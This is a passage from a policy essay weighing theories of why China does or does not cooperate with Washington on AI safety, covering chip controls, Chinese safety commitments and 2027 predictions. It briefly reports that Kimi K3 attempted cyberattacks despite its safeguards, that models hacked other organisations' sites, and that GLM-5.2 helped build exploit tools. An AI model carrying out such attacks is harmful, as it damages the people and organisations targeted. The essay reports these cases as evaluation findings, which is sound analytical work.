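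The renewed talks are weak evidence for either McGuire's theory or the theory that China negotiates more easily as an equal. They fit McGuire's because Beijing had just seen an American system worth fearing, and they fit the other because China was only months behind. But McGuire himself writes that Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue, so the talks resumed mainly because Washington changed its mind.

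| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | Behind, and complaining about chips | Confident after DeepSeek | About four to eight months behind |
| American president | Biden | Trump | Trump |
| American policy | Chip controls and talks on extreme risks | Little interest in safety talks | Talks, with tighter chip controls in November |
| Visible danger | Mostly hypothetical | Mostly hypothetical | Mythos, and AI models that hacked other organisations' sites |
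| What Beijing did | Objected to controls in Geneva, then accepted the nuclear statement | Held no official AI talks with Washington | Agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel |

We cannot separate the effect of China's progress from the effects of other changes, because there are only three periods to compare and at least four conditions changed across them. Researchers would need a period in which China caught up while American policy and the visible dangers stayed the same, or one in which a new danger appeared while China's gap with the United States stayed the same.

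Events in July 2026 come somewhat closer to such a test. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which alarmed many Americans, and the next day Xi gave his speech about keeping AI under human control. Chinese success evidently did not stop him from talking about the risk of losing it. But a speech is much easier to make than a concession, and his staff had probably drafted this one before the release.

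### Safety work inside China

The more safety work China already does, the more easily Beijing can present an international agreement as its own policy. Since 2023, regulators have required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, though the regulators have been more concerned with forbidden content than with catastrophic risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary commitments to test their models for serious risks and set up safety teams.

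Shanghai AI Lab has gone further by writing its own tests for extreme risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to Anthropic's. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that both countries now take such risks seriously. If their scientists get similar results independently, Chinese officials would not have to take an American company's word for the danger.

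The safeguards on Chinese models are less impressive than the commitments. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Both companies also let people download their models, so anyone can remove the safeguards.

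China took these steps while it was catching up, which is some evidence that a country near parity doesn't care only about the race. But none of them limits how capable a Chinese model may become, and companies can test a model and still release it. A promise not to publish dangerous models for download would be a harder test, because China's AI companies rely on free downloads to spread their technology abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would treat American pressure to make such a promise as an attempt to hold back its companies.

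### Chips in exchange for safety

If chips are what Beijing wants most, Washington could offer them in return for safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks it should consider this. According to Domino Theory, he calls the export controls "an act of aggression" and argues that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they did not stop China from building powerful AI.

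Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal, which he says Washington also rejected in 2024. He wants the two countries to discuss how to test models for extreme risks, while each withholds the methods and biological knowledge that could help someone misuse a model. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, go further and propose a dialogue without negotiation, in which each government would describe its best practices and adopt measures for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 nuclear statement, where, in their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

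MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as arms control, but he, like them, wants the present talks to stay narrow and leave out export controls. They disagree with him more about what pressure can achieve later. They do not want Washington to use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities, whereas McGuire wants a larger American lead so that Beijing will eventually accept limits.

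Under the Brookings approach, nobody makes a concession, so nobody can accuse Xi of yielding, and p is close to zero. But the approach offers China nothing to make up for a high K, so it can work only for measures that Beijing already wants or hardly minds. In the 1990s, Washington usually had to offer something in return when it asked China to give up missile sales.

Chips are a more dangerous reward than satellite launches were, because they would help China build the systems that the agreement is supposed to make safe. They may also be worth less to Beijing than Mallaby assumes. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) argued that China would keep replacing Western technology even if Washington lifted the controls. In 2026, Beijing left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong.

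Rented computing power may be a better offer for Washington to make. Chinese laboratories want it, it competes less with Chinese chipmakers inside China, and Washington can withdraw it by letting a licence expire. Washington could license a fixed amount for six months at a time while both countries carried out agreed tests. Some officials in Beijing would object that Washington was demanding concessions for something it took away in November, and would worry that agreeing would invite another restriction. They would worry less if American companies had to carry out the same tests.

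Even a dialogue without concessions can arouse suspicion. Jeannette Chu, a former American export-control official in Beijing, said in July that talks help Washington see where Chinese AI is going, and that a country which shuts itself out cannot understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Remarks like hers give some Chinese experts more reason to fear that joint tests could become a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, a concern Geopolitechs reports they already have.

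### What each theory predicts for 2027

The November rule may widen the American lead, so 2027 could provide better evidence than the past three years. More meetings, and perhaps an agreed list of AI incidents, would be consistent with all the theories, since neither would slow Chinese development much. Telling the theories apart would require Washington to propose something that would slow it more, such as barring companies in both countries from publishing a model for download until it passes tests that both governments helped to write.

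| Theory | If the American lead grows to 18 months | If it stays below eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Fear (McGuire) | Beijing accepts the rule, and cares most about what it restricts in America | Beijing keeps talking but rejects the rule |
| Equality | Beijing rejects the rule and blames American pressure | Beijing accepts the rule if it helped to write it |
| Race (Anthropic's memo) | American companies test for longer, and Washington regulates more | Both governments resist the rule, and companies shorten their tests |

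If Beijing accepted the rule while it was close behind, that would count against both McGuire's theory and the race theory. A refusal would fit both, so it would not show whether Beijing was waiting to catch up or afraid of losing a close race. A larger American lead would be a better test of McGuire's theory against the equality theory, because the two predict opposite responses from Beijing.

Supporters of each theory could still explain away a failed prediction. If Beijing refused concessions while 18 months behind, McGuire could say that it still hoped to catch up. If it refused near parity, those who expect parity to make concessions easier could blame the November rule. Both sides would learn more if they settled beforehand on a measure of the gap, such as CAISI's, and on which agreement would count as a real concession.

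The cause of a delay may also matter. The US government issued the chip rule, while American companies introduced the safeguards against distillation. If Chinese officials became less cooperative after delays caused by the rule but not after similar delays caused by the safeguards, they would be reacting to Washington's pressure and not only to their position in the race. This comparison would not show that if they saw the safeguards as part of the same American campaign, as Yuyuan Tantian's attack on Anthropic suggests some might.
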